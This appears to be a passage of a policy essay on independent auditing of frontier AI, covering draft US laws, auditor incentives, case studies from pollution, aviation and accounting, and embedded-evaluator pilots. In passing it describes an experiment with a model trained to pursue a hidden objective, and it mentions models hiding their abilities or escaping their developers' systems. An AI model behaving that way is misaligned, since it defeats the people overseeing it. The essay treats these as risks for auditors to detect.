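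### What AI assessors still need

Medical device assessors could at least draw on decades of technical standards. For frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology warned in June 2026 that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The House bills have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for writing minimum requirements. That is enough time to specify what a report must contain, but probably not enough to develop a reliable test for whether a model could help someone make a virus.

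Some of the work could start sooner. An experienced auditor can already check whether a company followed its own procedures, and there are established standards for protecting computer systems from theft. NVLAP accredits each laboratory only for the tests it can do well. Commerce could do the same for AI, licensing assessors for computer security first and for biological risks later. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It would let an IVO hire specialist subcontractors, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

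There are also few qualified assessors. A handful of organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, have tested leading models before release, and many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies. Commerce would have to decide whether a former OpenAI engineer is independent of the industry. If it excluded everyone with such a background, the remaining assessors might not understand the models they were assessing.

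More assessors may enter the market once the law requires companies to hire them. But the market could also stay small, as it did for voting machine testing, where only two laboratories held federal accreditation for several years. Only a few AI companies would count as very large developers, so there might not be enough work to support many assessors.

GAAIA's fixed deadline could require companies to hire a licensed assessor before any existed. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by starting the requirement one year after Commerce first licenses an IVO with room for a client. However, one small IVO would start that year for every very large developer already covered, even if it could serve only one of them. If Commerce never licensed anyone, the requirement would never begin. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting the first licence, although the Government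 Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough IVOs.

Assessors need good access as well as skill. In a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, but the result suggests that an assessor who can only question a model could miss something important.

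The experiment also suggests a way to accredit AI assessors. Accreditation bodies test laboratories by giving them paint with a known amount of lead. Commerce could similarly give applicants a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it. This would test an assessor's skill directly, though an assessor that found a planted fault might still miss one that arose by accident.

Wider access also makes it easier for spies to steal the weights. The FRONTIER Act lets companies require compliance auditors to work on company premises and limit what the auditors copy or take away. For licensed assessors, it allows "reasonable security protocols" but drops GAAIA's explicit permission for "access limitations". If assessors work on the company's computers, Congress could follow the EU and let them require the company to turn off logging of their tests.

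## Can assessors paid by AI companies be kept independent?

An assessor that relies on an AI company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that company. Suppose the San Francisco company can choose between two licensed assessors, one that delayed a rival's launch by finding a serious flaw and one that has never delayed anyone. The lenient one would cause it less trouble. If companies keep choosing lenient assessors, strict ones lose business and others learn to be lenient. Bullock expects this "race to the bottom" under Illinois's AISMA, where only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

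A flat fee does not remove the conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessor who earns the same whatever it finds may still fear losing future work or access if its report is unfavorable.

Audits also fail for reasons unrelated to money. The assessor may lack the skill to find a fault, or the company may hide it. Rules about who pays do little to fix either problem, so it matters why audits have failed in industries that have used assessors for longer.

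### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from polluting factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state.

Gujarat had required yearly audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost roughly $800, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

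The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
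- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers re-measured a sample of plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings.

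The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from picking more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

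The regulator punished serious polluters, so plants had good reason to respond to honest reports. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An AI law that let companies ignore audits might make reports more honest without making models safer.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so nobody can say which mattered most. The auditors' reported readings rose sharply when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped independently of the other changes, but that comparison was not randomised.

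Congress could copy random assignment and central payment almost unchanged. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, but two teams trying to get around a model's safeguards may get different results because one is more skilled or the company has updated the model between tests. The government could reduce this problem by making companies keep the exact version that the assessor tested. Accuracy bonuses need a known right answer, which for AI might come from models with planted faults.

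The experiment also provides little evidence about skill, because Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure soot, and changing their incentives was enough to make most of them report it. Changing how AI assessors are paid will not teach them to detect a model that hides its abilities.

### Boeing, breast implants and Enron

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing employees, an extreme conflict of interest because Boeing selected and paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

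But the FAA also lacked information. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made that software more powerful late in the design, and it admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the change. An inspector with no ties to Boeing could have missed the danger if deceived in the same way.

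Congress dealt with both problems in 2020. Boeing still pays the employees who act on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve them, and the law penalises managers who pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system.

The PIP breast implant fraud went undetected mostly because the assessor had too little access. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP paid, had certified the company's quality controls for years. It announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. It did not test the implants or compare them with PIP's purchase records. French government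 inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

A notified body that wanted to keep its client had little reason to look for fraud, but the rules at the time did not require it to do so either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on warning signs. The EU now requires a surprise visit at least once every five years, with tests on product samples, but the companies being assessed still pay the notified bodies.

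Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron is a clear example of a conflict of interest. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen had skilled staff. Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, but Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

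Enron's fees made up less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, but they mattered to the Houston partners who managed the account. The case therefore does not quite fit the warning Brundage and colleagues draw from it, which is about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. A rule that caps an AI assessor's income from any one company would not address pressure on individual staff unless it also covered how the assessor pays and promotes them.

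Before 2002, big American accounting firms largely policed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron fell. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Congress also barred auditors from doing most consulting for their audit clients and made a committee of independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

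Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. It picks riskier audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower. Even so, auditing is still unreliable after twenty years of inspections, though the inspections do let the public see this.

### Who pays today's AI assessors?

Several of the best-known AI assessors avoid fees from the companies they test. The nonprofit METR is funded by donations and does not accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, for its own research as well as its evaluations. A company that disliked a report could still threaten to withdraw that access.

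Donations could also bias assessors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some assessors for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Assessors might overstate danger if their donors expect disaster, or understate it if they depend on a developer. Random re-testing would help expose either bias.

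Access has been a bigger constraint than money. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for assessors and would benefit from more auditing, found that most outside testers at the end of 2025 had only the access an ordinary customer has. The few with early access usually had a few weeks at most, and often only days. They worked under confidential contracts that the developer negotiated case by case.

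Testing only the finished model misses problems that appear during development. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. More than 100 researchers and other practitioners then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that assessors keep editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company.

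According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started giving METR this access in October, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm that had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Using Accenture appears to conflict with the forum's condition on other business.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and will see the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce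 itself calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much narrower than promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. The table compares what each group may publish. Apollo's terms are as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

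| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
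| What the assessor may disclose | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because a model can escape or sabotage its developer's systems before it is released. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no government office is guaranteed a copy.

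METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, was subject to an earlier restriction of this kind. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared confidential information. There is no sign that OpenAI removed a damaging finding, but the arrangement would have allowed it to, and readers had only METR's candour to rely on.

Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, which looks less like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An assessor that its client might buy has a conflict of interest even if it charges nothing. Still, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme overall, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

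### Which safeguards would help?

Having the government assign assessors most directly addresses the problem of assessors competing to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency would no longer win contracts. Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act include this approach. A company should still be able to object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or poor security. But if it could reject assessors without giving a reason, it would soon be choosing its own again. A random draw among qualified assessors would also be harder for a president to manipulate than an official's decision.

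A company could still offer favours to an assessor assigned to it. It could hint at a job for the lead assessor, or supply free computing for the assessor's other research. Congress would also need to set a waiting period before assessors can join a company they have audited, and to fund the computing that assessors need.

Pooled fees work best when assessors are also assigned to companies. Duflo and colleagues point out that if plants could still choose their auditors, a central pool would let them shop for a lenient one. It also matters who runs the pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would make each assessor less dependent on a single company, but if the industry controlled later payments, assessors would still have to please the companies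 as a group. A compulsory levy collected by a public body would avoid this.

Having the government re-test a sample of assessments may be the most useful addition, since it also catches honest mistakes. The sample could be small. If five developers each had two assessments a year, checking 20% of them would mean two re-tests a year, which CAISI could probably manage even at its present size. Two re-tests would be too few to rank the assessors, but assessors that didn't know which reports the government would check would have a reason to be careful with all of them. Re-testers would need the same access as the original team, because without it they could repeat only the easy parts.

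Rotation has a weaker record. Gujarat's auditors were making up readings despite a three-year limit, and a company that chooses each new assessor can replace one lenient firm with another. In 2002 Congress required American audit firms to change the lead partner on each account every five years, but did not require companies to change firms, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended it. The same compromise suits AI, because a new organisation might need months to understand a developer's systems, while changing only the lead assessor would bring a fresh view and keep the existing organisation's knowledge.

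Liability punishes carelessness only after someone has been hurt. Andersen faced ruinous lawsuits and still approved Enron's accounts, and women with PIP implants were in court with TÜV Rheinland for more than a decade. These cases are a reason not to rely on lawsuits, but the near-immunity in the House bills goes too far. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which assessors get legal protection only if they followed established good practice.

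Publishing assessments costs little and lets outsiders compare assessors, but a verdict alone is not enough. Andersen's opinions on Enron were public, and its audits still failed. A useful report would list what the assessor asked to see, what the company refused and how that affected the conclusions, as Transluce and Apollo plan to do. Companies can fairly ask for some delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a fault before publication. The law should set a deadline so that a slow repair cannot keep a finding secret indefinitely, and the regulator should get the full report at once.

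### Cost, leaks and a shortage of assessors

The fees would be small for the largest developers. A 0.1% levy on a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue would raise $5 million, half of CAISI's annual budget. Staff time and delayed launches could cost them much more, so the rules should apply equally to every large developer.

The risk of leaks is a stronger objection, especially to assigning assessors to companies. A company might trust an assessor it has worked with for years but object to one that audited its main competitor last month and could accidentally carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving only part of the assessment team access to the most sensitive material. They also want to stop the company from watching the tests, but that will be difficult in pilots like Transluce's, where OpenAI provides the devices.

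The shortage of assessors may limit independence more than any of this. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide, including those in government institutes, work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies. Under the paper's proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, but other team members could take part if they disclosed theirs. Other fields usually treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI assessors could meet this test, because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

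Congress could begin random assignment with compliance audits, which ordinary audit firms can already do. Many of those firms also sell consulting to AI companies or resell their products, so Congress would also need to ban consulting, as it did after Enron. For specialist work such as biological testing, there may be only two or three qualified teams for some years, and choosing randomly among them would change little. Independence in that work would have to depend more on re-testing and full reports to the regulator.
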